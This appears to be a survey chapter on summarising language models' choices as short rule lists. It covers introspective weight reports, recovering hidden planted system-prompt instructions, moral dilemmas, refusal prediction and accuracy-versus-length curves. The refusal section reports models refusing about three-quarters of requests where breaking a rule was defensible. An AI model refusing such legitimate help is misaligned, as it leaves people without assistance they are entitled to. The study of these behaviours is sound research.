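If a model could state accurately how much each feature matters to it, researchers might not need to fit anything to its choices. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 fictional characters, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each character weighed five attributes, with weights picked at random so that the models couldn't guess them from common sense. The training data never included the weights.

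The researchers estimated the weights behind each model's new choices with logistic regression, which fits a weighted score to yes-or-no outcomes. They asked each model to report its weights in a separate conversation. For GPT-4o, the reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54, so the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the estimated weights. Before GPT-4o had learned the characters' choices, its reports correlated at only 0.10 with the same weights. After further training on accurate reports about half the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. GPT-4o-mini's results were similar. The extra training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

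A model can learn to choose consistently long before it can describe how it chooses. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and compared stages of training. At an early stage, the weights behind Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate in the standard training, and the 4B and 8B models' reports tended to be wrong in the opposite direction.

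Choices and reports depended on more similar parts of the network in the accurate late-stage models than in the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues added a small trained component to the early and late versions of Qwen3-32B for each of 32 new characters. They scored how much each part of the component mattered for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical patterns.

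An accurate report still doesn't prove that a model has inspected its own workings. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment where models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well. Plunkett and colleagues' random weights rule out that kind of shortcut, but Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett's models may have been recalling stored facts about themselves instead of observing a decision.

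This dispute matters less for prediction, because a reported weight is useful if it predicts unseen choices, regardless of how the model produced it. The safest approach is to ask the target model which features matter and then estimate their weights from its choices.

### Planting rules to see if an algorithm finds them

Nobody knows the correct rules behind a model's real judgments, so it is hard to tell whether an algorithm has found them. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by giving five models hidden instructions and trying to recover the conditions that triggered them. The models were explaining topics in climate, health and gender equality, so the rules concern writing style, not value judgments.

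Each model first rated between 4,179 and 10,544 topics from 1 to 5 on eleven features, including how common, positive, controversial and interdisciplinary the topic was. A program then added an instruction to the system prompt whenever a topic's ratings met a condition. There were three sets of instructions:

- In the simplest set, the model wrote one sentence about topics rated 4 or lower for commonness, and several paragraphs about topics rated 5.
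- In the next, it wrote several paragraphs if a topic was rated at most 2 for commonness and at least 3 for positivity. If positivity was at least 4, it also described the topic in a negative and subjective way.
- The hardest set added convoluted language for topics rated 1, 3 or 5 for interdisciplinarity, but not 2 or 4.

Sovrano measured the length, readability, sentiment and subjectivity of each explanation, and had the model score it for framing, information overload and oversimplification. Pairing each condition with the measures it should affect gave 14 targets per model, of which three had a single condition, five had a combination of conditions, and six came from the hardest set.

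The main comparison was between a single decision tree and two methods that use many trees. *RuleFit* grows many small trees and turns each path through them into a candidate rule, such as "commonness at most 2 and positivity at least 3". It then fits a weighted sum of the rules with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.

Sovrano's own method, *RuleSHAP*, adds a measure of feature importance called SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction by averaging its effect over different combinations of the others. RuleSHAP uses important features more often when it grows trees. It also penalises rules built on them less, by minimising

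$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert v-Xw\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_j \frac{|w_j|}{\rho_j+\epsilon}$$

where $v$ holds the measured outputs, $X$ records which rules apply to which topics, $w_j$ is the weight of rule $j$, and $\rho_j$ is the average importance of its features. The constant $\alpha$ sets the overall penalty, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

The table shows how many of the 14 targets each method recovered exactly with its top-ranked rule, followed by the number of rules it produced.

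| Model | Single tree | RuleFit | RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0 (987 rules) | 4 (1,096) | 5 (943) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 (1,005) | 5 (1,681) | 9 (1,391) |
| GPT-4o | 0 (1,057) | 7 (2,489) | 11 (2,316) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 (1,058) | 3 (2,169) | 7 (1,747) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 (648) | 3 (1,422) | 8 (1,360) |

RuleSHAP recovered 40 of the 70 targets, compared with 22 for RuleFit. It found 10 of the 15 targets with a single condition, 18 of the 25 with a combination, and 12 of the 30 from the hardest set. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 are hard for any tree-based method to isolate, because separating them from 2 and 4 takes four cut-off points. Most of the improvement over RuleFit came from growing trees on important features. RuleSHAP recovered only 13 targets without that step, compared with 33 without the adjusted penalty.

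RuleSHAP's advantage over RuleFit nearly disappears if the aim is only to predict when an instruction applied. Sovrano compared the topics that matched each method's top rule with the topics that triggered the instruction, using a correlation where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The median was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. RuleFit's rules often had the wrong conditions but picked out nearly the same topics. This comparison didn't include the single trees, so their zero scores for exact matches don't show that they predicted badly. A path through a large tree can easily include one unnecessary condition, which is enough to prevent an exact match.

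The number of rules is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a short list. RuleSHAP needed between 943 and 2,316 rules to describe behaviour that came from a handful of instructions and the model's existing habits. For GPT-4o under the hardest set of instructions, the top rule for explanation length was correct and had an importance of 2,006. The next rule had an importance of 111 and mostly repeated the first with extra conditions. A reader who stopped at the first rule would have learned the main point, but the total number of rules is a poor guide to how simple the planted behaviour was.

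The test was also easier than a real one in one important way, because the table contained exactly the features that Sovrano had used to write the conditions. It may have been too hard in other ways, because some models followed the instructions only loosely, and no algorithm can recover a rule that a model mostly doesn't follow. In the simplest set, the correlation between commonness and length, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini but 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B.

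### Models' choices in moral dilemmas

The longest series of rule-like descriptions of language models' moral choices uses the Moral Machine, an online experiment where people decide whom a driverless car should hit. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) gave the dilemmas to language models, and *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extended the comparison to many more models. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), most models judged 10,000 dilemmas each, and reasoning models judged only the first 5,000.

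All three describe a model by nine numbers, one for each attribute, such as age, species, social status and whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. Each number is an *average marginal component effect*, the average change in the probability of a choice when that attribute changes. If a model spares the young in 80% of dilemmas between young and old people, and the old in the other 20%, the effect of youth is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

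The researchers used these numbers mainly to measure how far models are from people, which doesn't require predicting any single choice. To measure fidelity, one would have to add up the effects for each side, predict that the model spares the side with the higher total, and check these predictions on new dilemmas. Averages could also hide exceptions. If a model favours the young when everyone is crossing legally and the old when everyone is crossing illegally, its average age effect might be zero even though age decides every case. A tree that splits on legality and then on age would capture this.

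Kidney allocation shows more clearly what form models' rules take. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) described patients as young or old, rare or frequent drinkers, and healthy or with skin cancer in remission, which gives eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

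A rule list for such a model can be short. "Choose the younger patient" decides 16 of the 28 pairs. If the model then ranks drinking and health just as strictly, in that order, a second rule decides another 8 pairs and a third decides the last 4. People also tended to put age first, but they might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had cancer. A strict priority order can't produce this pattern, but a weighted score can. If youth is worth three points, and light drinking and good health are worth two each, a young heavy drinker with cancer gets three points and a healthy older light drinker gets four.

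The models were also highly consistent. In another experiment, Dickerson and colleagues showed each model the same 14 pairs 60 times. Between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers differed from its usual choice for that pair, so a rule could match at most about 94% to 99.8% of its answers, depending on the model. Among people, 17.3% of answers went against the majority, so a single rule for the whole group could match at most about 83%. The models could see their earlier answers in the same conversation, which may have made them more consistent.

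Rules this simple may not carry over to a different version of the question. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 67.6% of people gave a kidney to a patient who had never engaged in harmful behaviour rather than one who had. Most of the 19 model configurations would not decide on that basis, and the models rated doing so much less fair than people did. A tree fitted to Llama 3.3's choices between drinkers would probably have predicted that the models would decide on that basis, though the two experiments used different models and the newer experiment also offered a random draw.

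### What people's choices look like

Researchers have done more work on interpretable models of human moral choices, and those choices show what a short list of principles might have to handle. Dickerson and colleagues fitted a decision tree to 30 choices about kidney allocation from each of 132 people and tested it on ten more from each. It predicted 77.6% of the new choices, slightly more than a small neural network or the best of four language models they had trained on the same data. When people could also choose to flip a coin, the tree's accuracy fell to 64.4%.

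In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on millions of people's Moral Machine choices. The model had about 104,000 parameters and correctly predicted 77.1% of choices in new dilemmas. A larger version reached 77.5% and one with embeddings half the size reached 76.5%, so size made little difference in this range. Adding a pregnant woman to one side raised the predicted probability of saving that side by about 12 percentage points, while adding a criminal lowered it by 10.

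Goel and colleagues also derived a weight for each of the 23 character types from the network's choices between pairs. Picking the side with the higher weighted total matched the network's choice in 92.1% of 350,000 test cases, compared with 77.7% for always picking the more common side. This match rate directly measures how well a short score imitates a network's moral choices, although the network was built only for these dilemmas.

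A score of this kind assumes that each feature has a fixed weight. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation and found many exceptions:

- Half of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature. Some counted having dependents but not how many, and some thought time on the waiting list mattered only after about five years.
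- Some features mattered only in combination. Two people gave weight to children only if the children, or the patient, were young.
- Four changed their minds during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't count, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life.

A tree can represent thresholds and combinations, but each one makes the tree larger. It can't represent someone who changes the rule while thinking about the case. People also split 14 to 6 on one pair of patients and 12 to 8 on another, so any single list would be wrong about at least 14 of those 40 choices. Keswani and colleagues argue for a separate model of each person, and doubt that any feasible number of fixed rules would cover every moral situation.

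Some language models seem easier to describe than people, at least when a prompt presents two patients as a short table of attributes, a format that makes simple rules more likely. When a model reads a long story, it has to select which details matter, and its judgment may change as it reasons, much as the interviewees' judgments did.

### Predicting refusals

Very little published work fits a decision tree or rule list directly to a language model's refusals. Researchers have sorted refusals into types, measured how often they occur and looked for their causes. Much of this work could supply data for a tree, but it doesn't show how accurate a short tree would be.

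Some refusals aren't value judgments, such as when a model declines a request because it can't open an attachment. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) mentions a taxonomy by Recum and colleagues, who divided refusals into 16 categories and trained classifiers to assign them automatically. These classifiers could remove refusals that only reflect a lack of ability, but they categorise refusals that have already happened, whereas a decision tree has to predict them from the request.

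The definition of a refusal also affects the rules. Pattison and colleagues separate helpful replies, outright refusals and deflections. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four categories, from full refusal to full compliance, and merges them into two for its main analysis. If a model often explains the general topic but leaves out the dangerous details, counting these replies as compliance instead of refusals, or the reverse, could change the tree's first split.

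*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* also contains a dataset that would suit a tree. The dataset has 300 requests on ten sensitive topics at five levels of harm, with two paraphrases of each. A third of the requests are borderline, and these are the most informative because a tree could probably predict the clearly safe and clearly harmful ones from the harm level alone. A model first predicts whether it will refuse and rates the harm of the request, then receives the same request in a new conversation. Its predictions would be a useful benchmark. If they were much more accurate than the tree's, the tree would be missing something the model can report.

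Harm alone may not be enough to predict refusals, though it is an obvious first feature. Pattison and colleagues cite evidence that models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse. They also cite a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between how safe a model is and how often it refuses harmless requests. Some of those requests contain words that often appear in harmful ones, so the invented table above included violent words.

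Pattison and colleagues tested whether models take account of good reasons to break a rule. They had Gemini 3 Pro Preview write 1,290 requests for help getting around a rule. In the control cases, the rule was fair and a model should refuse. In the others, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone had applied it unfairly, or the user had a justified exception. An automatic check removed any of these where a reasonable person could defend the rule. Eighteen model configurations then responded, and GPT-5.4 classified the replies without being shown which model had written them.

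The models refused 75.4% of the requests where breaking the rule was defensible, so the principle "Refuse to help anyone get round a rule" would have correctly predicted about three-quarters of these replies. Adding "unless the rule is unjust or the exception is justified" would make the principle more reasonable, but it would then predict help in all these cases and be right only 24.6% of the time. These percentages combine all the models, so either version could be much more or less accurate for a single model.

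The models engaged with the reason for breaking the rule in 57.5% of replies. If this figure and the refusal rate refer to the same replies, at least 32.9% engaged with the reason and still refused. A principle list based on a model's statements about unjust rules would then predict its refusals poorly.

Pattison and colleagues' dataset already has most of the data needed to fit a decision tree. Each case has labels for the type of authority, the reason the rule shouldn't apply, harm to others, legality, and the risk to the user if caught. A tree fitted to one model's replies could show which of these features the refusals depend on. If the model refused control cases and unjust-rule cases equally often, splitting first on whether the rule is fair wouldn't help predict refusals.

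Some refusals depend partly on chance, no matter how detailed the features are. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 harmful or borderline requests to four open reasoning models. They sampled five chains of reasoning for each request and five replies for each chain. For some requests, the model refused after one chain and complied after another, but it nearly always made the same choice across replies that followed the same chain.

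In one small model, the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether it refused a request. For one request, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated 15 continuations from each of several opening sentences. Two of the openings had almost the same meaning, but the model refused every time after one and complied nearly every time after the other. In GPT-OSS-20B, the decision tended to form more gradually.

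A tree given only the request can't predict which opening the model will happen to produce. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked more closely at requests whose compliance scores, which run from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation of at least 0.43. If every reply scored exactly 0 or 1, the less common outcome would occur at least 24% of the time, so the consistency ceiling for single replies would be at most 76%. These requests were unusually variable, and many others led to a refusal every time. For the variable ones, it makes more sense to sample many replies and have the tree predict the refusal rate.

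## Measuring how accuracy changes with the number of rules

Researchers score lists of several lengths and plot their accuracy on unseen cases against the number of rules. This *accuracy-versus-length curve* shows whether ten rules from a 30-rule list would do nearly as well as all 30. If the curve is almost flat after three rules, a reader can learn those three and ignore the rest.

### Drawing the curve

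The curve starts at zero rules, where its height is the empty-list baseline. For each longer list, researchers choose the rules on training cases only and score them on held-out cases. They repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds, which change the split of the cases and the candidate rules, and average the results:

$$A(k)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}F_s\bigl(C_k^{(s)}\bigr)$$

Here $C_k^{(s)}$ is the list of $k$ rules from run $s$, $F_s$ is its accuracy on that run's held-out cases, and $S$ is the number of runs. A horizontal line should mark the consistency ceiling. The rules leave little unexplained if the curve levels off just below that line, but they are missing something if it levels off 20 points lower.

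Neighbouring points on the accuracy curve often differ by less than the standard error of either one. Suppose a list scores 85% on 600 test cases, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. Adding a rule changes 20 predictions, correcting 14 and making 6 wrong, so accuracy rises by 1.3 points. Although this gain is smaller than the standard error of the list's accuracy, it is fairly likely to be real, because the other 580 predictions are the same for both lists and add no error to the comparison. Counting only the predictions that changed, the standard error of the gain is about 0.7 points.

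If researchers choose the length of the list by its accuracy on the test cases, that accuracy will tend to overstate how well the list predicts new cases, because the highest score is partly luck. They can avoid this by setting aside a third group of cases and using it only to pick the length.

### Adding rules one by one or searching again

A search can add one rule to the previous list or build a new list from scratch at each length. The two approaches can give different accuracy curves for the same judgments.

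Suppose a model refused six of ten requests, three about weapons and three about drugs. Four of the six, two on each topic, asked for help buying something. The four requests that the model answered did not involve weapons, drugs or buying. With no rules, we predict that the model will answer every request, and we are right about four. The best single rule, "refuse to help people buy things", raises the number of correct predictions to eight. Adding a rule about weapons raises it to nine, and adding another about drugs raises it to ten.

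A fresh search for the best two rules would drop the rule about buying and choose the rules about weapons and drugs, which together get all ten cases right. One curve therefore reaches full accuracy at three rules and the other at two, even though the judgments are the same.

Searching all possible lists afresh for each length soon becomes impossible, because there are roughly $3\times10^{25}$ ways to choose 30 principles from 100 candidates. The *greedy* algorithm that Clifford and colleagues used never drops a principle once it has chosen it, so it has to score only 2,565 lists. A greedy curve is also easier to interpret because each step shows the effect of adding one principle, whereas two lists from separate searches may have no principles in common.

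The amount of computation also depends on the executor. A majority vote can reuse the annotator's stored votes at every list length, but a language-model judge has to reread all the test cases with each new list. Clifford and colleagues therefore drew their curve only for the vote.

### A curve for three planted rules

Findeis and colleagues measured how accuracy changed with the number of principles when the labels followed a known number of rules, reusing their 30 pairs about pets, colours and ice cream. ICAI returned one, three, five or ten principles, and GPT-3.5-Turbo used them to label the pairs. The table gives the percentage of labels matched over six runs.

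| Principles | Average | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8 | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 52.2 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| 3 | 75.0 | 63.3 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 96.7 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 70.0 | 96.7 |

Accuracy rises steeply up to five principles and little after that. The gain from five to ten is too small to distinguish from chance with six runs. Accuracy was also measured on the same pairs that the principles came from, so the scores don't show how it would change with the number of principles on new cases.

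The curve levels off at about five principles, although the labels followed only three rules. Three principles were enough for a perfect score in one run, but the other five runs averaged 70%, close to the 67% expected from following one rule correctly and guessing on the other two-thirds of the pairs. Findeis and colleagues explain that with only three principles, ICAI has to find a different one for each rule, which is error-prone. Five principles leave room for a duplicate or a mistake. The length at which a curve flattens therefore includes some spare rules that were needed for the search but not for making the judgments.

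The starting point is also uncertain, because the 37.8% comes from a different prompt. In the prompt with principles, the model is supposed to choose at random when no principle applies, so an empty list should score about 50%. The first principle therefore added either 14 points or 2, depending on the baseline.

### When more principles make a vote worse

Clifford and colleagues tested lists of different lengths on their three datasets of human choices. With refined principles, the majority vote improved little after 20 to 30 principles, so they used 30 in their main experiments. Shorter lists gave noisy results for some datasets and models. Refined principles did better than ordinary ones at every length.

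On Chatbot Arena, accuracy fell once the list grew beyond 20 to 30 principles. Clifford and colleagues attribute this to the later principles, which were worse and could outvote the better ones. For example, suppose three principles apply to every pair, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Adding two principles that are no better than coin tosses lowers this to 72.1%. Even principles that beat chance can lower accuracy, since the two new ones would each have to be right about 60% of the time to keep the majority at 78.4%.

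Accuracy falls partly because every principle gets an equal vote. The greedy algorithm also keeps adding principles until it reaches the target length, even if every remaining candidate lowers accuracy on the training pairs. Weighting the votes, or stopping when no candidate helps, would probably remove some of the decline. The decline is therefore weak evidence about how many considerations people had in mind when they voted on Chatbot Arena.

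### Overfitting as the list grows

A search can also pick rules that fit the training cases by luck. Suppose 100 principles apply to every pair and choose between the two responses at random. On the 520 training pairs that Clifford and colleagues used for AlpacaEval, the most accurate principle would be right about 55.5% of the time. On the 65 pairs that Findeis and colleagues used for the same dataset, it would be right about 65.5% of the time. On new pairs, it would be right half the time. Each rule added to the list gives the search another chance to pick one that fits only by luck.

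Training scores can therefore make a long list look much more useful than it is. With ordinary principles, the accuracy of Clifford and colleagues' majority vote fell from 69.5% on training pairs to 60.7% on test pairs, losing 45% of its apparent gain over a 50% baseline. With refined principles, accuracy fell from 70.2% to 64.6%, losing 28% of the gain. Judged by training scores alone, the two kinds of list look almost equally good.

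Collecting more cases reduces overfitting. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, plotted the fidelity of decision trees against their number of nodes. Like TREPAN, their algorithm obtained new labelled cases from the original model while it built the tree, which greatly reduced overfitting in the larger trees. Their trees had higher fidelity at every size than trees built by two older algorithms. One of the older algorithms generated cases and discarded those that didn't belong in the current branch, so it found few new cases for the deeper branches.

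### J-Miner

In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) produced detailed curves for small language models that they had fine-tuned to classify texts. All the scores measure fidelity to these classifiers' own decisions. Six of the tasks had two classes: spam, sentiment, formality, film reviews, toxicity and sarcasm. Of these six, only toxicity comes close to a value judgment.

J-Miner gets its candidate rules from the classifier's internal states. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a state, which is a long list of numbers, for every token. J-Miner uses a technique called the Jacobian lens to estimate how each state would affect the final layer. It then uses the model's output step to turn the result into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and keeps the top three words at each position in a range of later layers.

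Each word becomes a binary variable that is on if the word ranked in the top three anywhere in the text. For "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variables "worse" and "amazing" were both on, although neither word is in the text. On average, fewer than 10% of activations matched a word in the text. J-Miner excludes words such as "toxic" and "spam", which could reveal the verdict.

J-Miner ranks the variables by how much more often they are on for one verdict than for the other. If "hate" were on for 70% of the comments that the classifier called toxic and 10% of the rest, its difference would be 0.6. The program takes the top $K$ variables and fits a weighted score,

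$$z = b+\sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j c_j$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if variable $j$ is on and 0 if it is off, $w_j$ is its weight, and $b$ is a constant. It predicts one class if $z$ is above zero and the other if not. At each length it keeps the earlier variables but fits all the weights again.

The table shows fidelity on held-out texts, in percent. Gao and colleagues put the same candidates in 100 random orders, and the last row gives the median result, averaged over the six tasks.

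| Variables | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 95.0 | 96.7 | 98.0 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Toxicity | 77.8 | 86.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 90.8 |
| Sarcasm | 58.3 | 63.7 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 75.0 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
| Average of six tasks | 76.7 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 88.8 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| Average, random order | 53.2 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 62.1 | 68.3 | 74.2 | 79.8 |

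With 16 variables, J-Miner's ranked order was 20.6 points more accurate than random orders, before rounding. Its two highest-ranked variables predicted judgments slightly more accurately than 64 variables in random order. The ranked and random orders used the same classifiers and candidates, so the curve depends on the quality of the search as well as the simplicity of the decisions.

The choice of candidates matters just as much. Gao and colleagues also built rules from the literal words in each text. For spam, fidelity rose from 73.3% with one word to 94.0% with 32, still below the 95.0% reached with a single internal variable. Counting words would therefore make the spam classifier seem far more complicated than counting internal variables would.

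### The smallest number of variables that works

Gao and colleagues define a *minimum budget*, the smallest number of variables that keeps the error rate within a chosen tolerance $\delta$:

$$K^{*}_{\delta}=\min\bigl\{|V| : \Pr[\hat f_V(x)\neq f(x)]\le\delta\bigr\}$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $V$ is a set of variables, and $\hat f_V$ is a rule that uses them. The budget depends on which variables and kinds of rule one allows, but not on how well anyone searches.

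Any rule that meets the target gives an upper limit on the minimum budget. To get a lower limit, Gao and colleagues tested every variable alone and every pair. For toxicity, the best variable matched 83.2% of the decisions in the cases used to build the rules, and the best pair matched 90.5%, so the minimum budget for 90% fidelity on those cases is two. The minimum is one for spam, three for formality, and at least three for each of the other tasks. J-Miner had excluded variables that were on in fewer than 3% of cases, but including them couldn't have changed these results, because each could alter fewer than 3% of the predictions.

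On new comments, the best pair of rules for toxicity matched only 86.3% of decisions, and the shortest list in the table to reach 90% had 16 rules. With 600 test comments, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the exact length at which a curve crosses a threshold is partly due to chance.

Gao and colleagues prove that finding the minimum budget is NP-hard, so no known method always finds it quickly. Their proof uses *set cover*, the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together include every item.

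The earlier refusal example has the same structure. Each refused request is an item, and each rule is the set of refused requests it matches. No rule matches a request that the model answered, so a list is perfect if and only if it matches every refused request. If it missed one, that request could not be distinguished from the answered ones by the rules. The shortest perfect list is therefore the smallest cover, so a fast way to find it would also solve set cover quickly.

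The proof concerns the hardest cases, and J-Miner's simple ranking worked well at the rule lengths that Gao and colleagues could check. Its top two variables averaged 81.1% accuracy on held-out texts, compared with 82.1% for the pairs found by exhaustive search. Nobody knows how far its 16-variable rules are from the best possible, because even the smallest pool of 521 candidates allows about $10^{30}$ sets of 16, too many to search exhaustively.

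### What else can raise fidelity

Fidelity can rise without any change to the rules. Gao and colleagues trained a separate small model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, then applied the original rules to its predictions. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, even though the small model got all 16 variables right for only 18.4% of texts. When they also trained the small model on the classifier's verdicts, fidelity rose to 93.3%, but the small model's predictions of the variables became less accurate overall.

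The small model's mistakes mostly shifted the score towards the classifier's output. An annotator that applies written principles could raise the accuracy curve in the same way if its votes are biased towards the target model's choices.

High fidelity can also come mainly from cases where the target gives the expected answer. When Gao and colleagues refitted the rule weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's labels, fidelity to the classifier was still 88.7%. On the 281 texts that the classifier got wrong, the original rules reproduced 66.2% of its errors and the refitted rules reproduced 63.7%. For a chat model, a separate curve for the cases where the model disagrees with most people would help, since those cases reveal the most about its own values.

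The variables seem somewhat connected to what drives the classifier's decisions. Gao and colleagues deleted the words linked to the most influential variable in each text and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. It did so 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted the same number of random words.

### Reading the shape

A curve may plateau early, as the spam curve does, because a few considerations settle nearly every case or because the search has run out of good candidates. The toxicity curve hardly rises between 16 and 64 variables, yet the rules still mispredict about 9% of decisions. Inconsistency can't explain these errors, because a frozen classifier gives the same text the same label every time. The mispredicted decisions may depend on information that the variables don't record, or on combinations that a weighted score can't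 express.

The curve may also be flat from the start if the executor already matches most of the judgments without a list.

A curve has a long tail when accuracy keeps rising slowly as variables are added. In the sarcasm curve, doubling the list from 32 to 64 variables added 4.1 points, or about an eighth of a point per variable. A long tail may mean that the judge makes many small exceptions, or that it follows one simple idea that the candidates capture badly, so the search needs dozens of weakly predictive variables to approximate it. Trying a different set of candidates can help distinguish these explanations, because a better set should shorten the tail only if the underlying idea is simple.

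If accuracy falls as the list grows, there is usually a problem with the list or the executor. If it falls on test cases while rising on training cases, the new rules are fitting noise. If it falls on both, then probably either bad rules are outvoting good ones or a language model executor can't reliably follow so many instructions.

An accuracy curve can flatten even when every rule is followed equally strictly. Suppose a judge ranks seven kinds of wrongdoing from worst to least bad and follows the ranking perfectly. Knowing which kind is worst settles six of the 21 possible pairs, knowing the second worst settles five more, and so on down to one. With random guesses on the remaining pairs, expected accuracy with zero to six rules is 50%, 64%, 76%, 86%, 93%, 98% and 100%. The later rules add less only because the earlier ones have settled most of the pairs.

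### Chat models' moral judgments and refusals

Nobody appears to have published a curve like this for a chat model's own moral judgments or refusals. The closest studies each provide one or two points.

Wasson and colleagues tested rankings like the seven-way one on five chat models, though they only checked complete rankings. In 6 of its 12 sets of choices, GPT-5.2 followed a single ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, so its curves for those sets would look much like the ideal one. DeepSeek's choices fitted a ranking in nine sets, but never with 90% probability on every pair, so even a complete ranking might miss many of its individual answers. Across all five models, 36 sets fitted a ranking, and physical harm came first or second in 28 of them, so a rule about physical harm would often be a good first rule.

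We can calculate the start of a curve for kidney allocation from the results of Dickerson and colleagues. For DeepSeek-V3, using "choose the younger patient" where it applies and guessing on the other pairs gives an expected accuracy of 79%, up from 50% with no rules. The curve could hardly have been long, because each patient had only three attributes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, tested whether a simple rule describes how models weigh a person's good and bad acts. They asked ten frontier models which of two people was morally better. In one part of the test each person had done one thing, and in the other each had done two, such as an exceptionally good deed and a minor wrong. They used the models' choices to give each act and each pair of acts a rating like those used in chess.

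Adding up the ratings of a person's two acts explained, on average across models, 73% of the variation in the ratings of people, with a range from 56% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 80% for Qwen3.5-Flash. Counting "add up the acts" as one rule would understate the length of the description, because using it also requires the ratings of the 20 acts that made up the 160 people.

The models also departed from simple addition. All ten preferred someone with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong to someone with two minor virtues, even though the acts' ratings added up to nearly the same total. The average lead was 35 points, which on the usual chess scale means winning about 55% of comparisons, so a second rule for extreme virtues would probably improve predictions only slightly. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure what share of individual choices either rule would predict.

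For refusals, the closest thing to a data point on accuracy versus number of rules is the blanket rule, which would match about three-quarters of the replies to Pattison and colleagues' defensible requests. Nobody has measured how much a second or third rule would improve accuracy for any single model.

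## Converting rules and errors into bits

A curve based on the number of rules is easy to distort, because a principle with ten exceptions counts as one rule, while near-duplicates of one idea count separately. Description length avoids both problems by measuring everything a reader needs to reproduce the judgments: the wording of the rules and their exceptions, plus the cases the rules get wrong.

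Counting a numerical model's adjustable parameters is also an unreliable way to measure its complexity. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of how people choose between gambles. Each has two parameters, but one can imitate a much wider range of choices. Its complexity, which depends on how many different sets of choices it could fit well, is 5.12 nats, compared with 1.88 for the other theory (a nat is about 1.44 bits). When Cueva simulated choices from the more restricted theory, two common criteria that penalise the number of parameters picked the right theory 48% of the time, while a criterion based on description length picked it 99% of the time.

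### The two-part code

Suppose Alice has a target model's answers to $N$ yes-or-no questions, and Bob has the questions but not the answers. Alice could send one bit per answer. She could instead send a list of principles followed by corrections, which is a *two-part code*:

$$L = L(\text{rules}) + L(\text{judgments}\mid\text{rules})$$

Bob gives the principles to an executor that he and Alice share, and then reverses the predictions that Alice marks as wrong. If a share $e$ of the predictions is wrong, there are about $2^{N H(e)}$ ways to place the errors, so marking them takes about $N\cdot H(e)$ bits, where

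$$H(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

At an error rate of $e=0.2$, $H(e)$ is 0.722, so correcting 200 errors in 1,000 judgments takes about 722 bits. At $e=0.5$, the corrections take one bit per judgment, so the rules save nothing.

The table shows an invented example in which every principle costs 40 bits and the model says yes and no equally often.

| Principles | Accuracy | Bits for principles | Total, 1,000 judgments | Total, 10,000 judgments |
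|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 70% | 40 | 921 | 8,853 |
| 5 | 80% | 200 | 922 | 7,419 |
| 10 | 83% | 400 | 1,058 | 6,977 |
| 30 | 85% | 1,200 | 1,810 | 7,298 |

With 1,000 judgments, one principle gives the shortest message, nearly tied with five, while ten principles make the message longer than sending the answers with no rules. With 10,000 judgments, ten principles give the shortest message. The two columns differ only in the amount of data, not in the model's values or the accuracy of each list.

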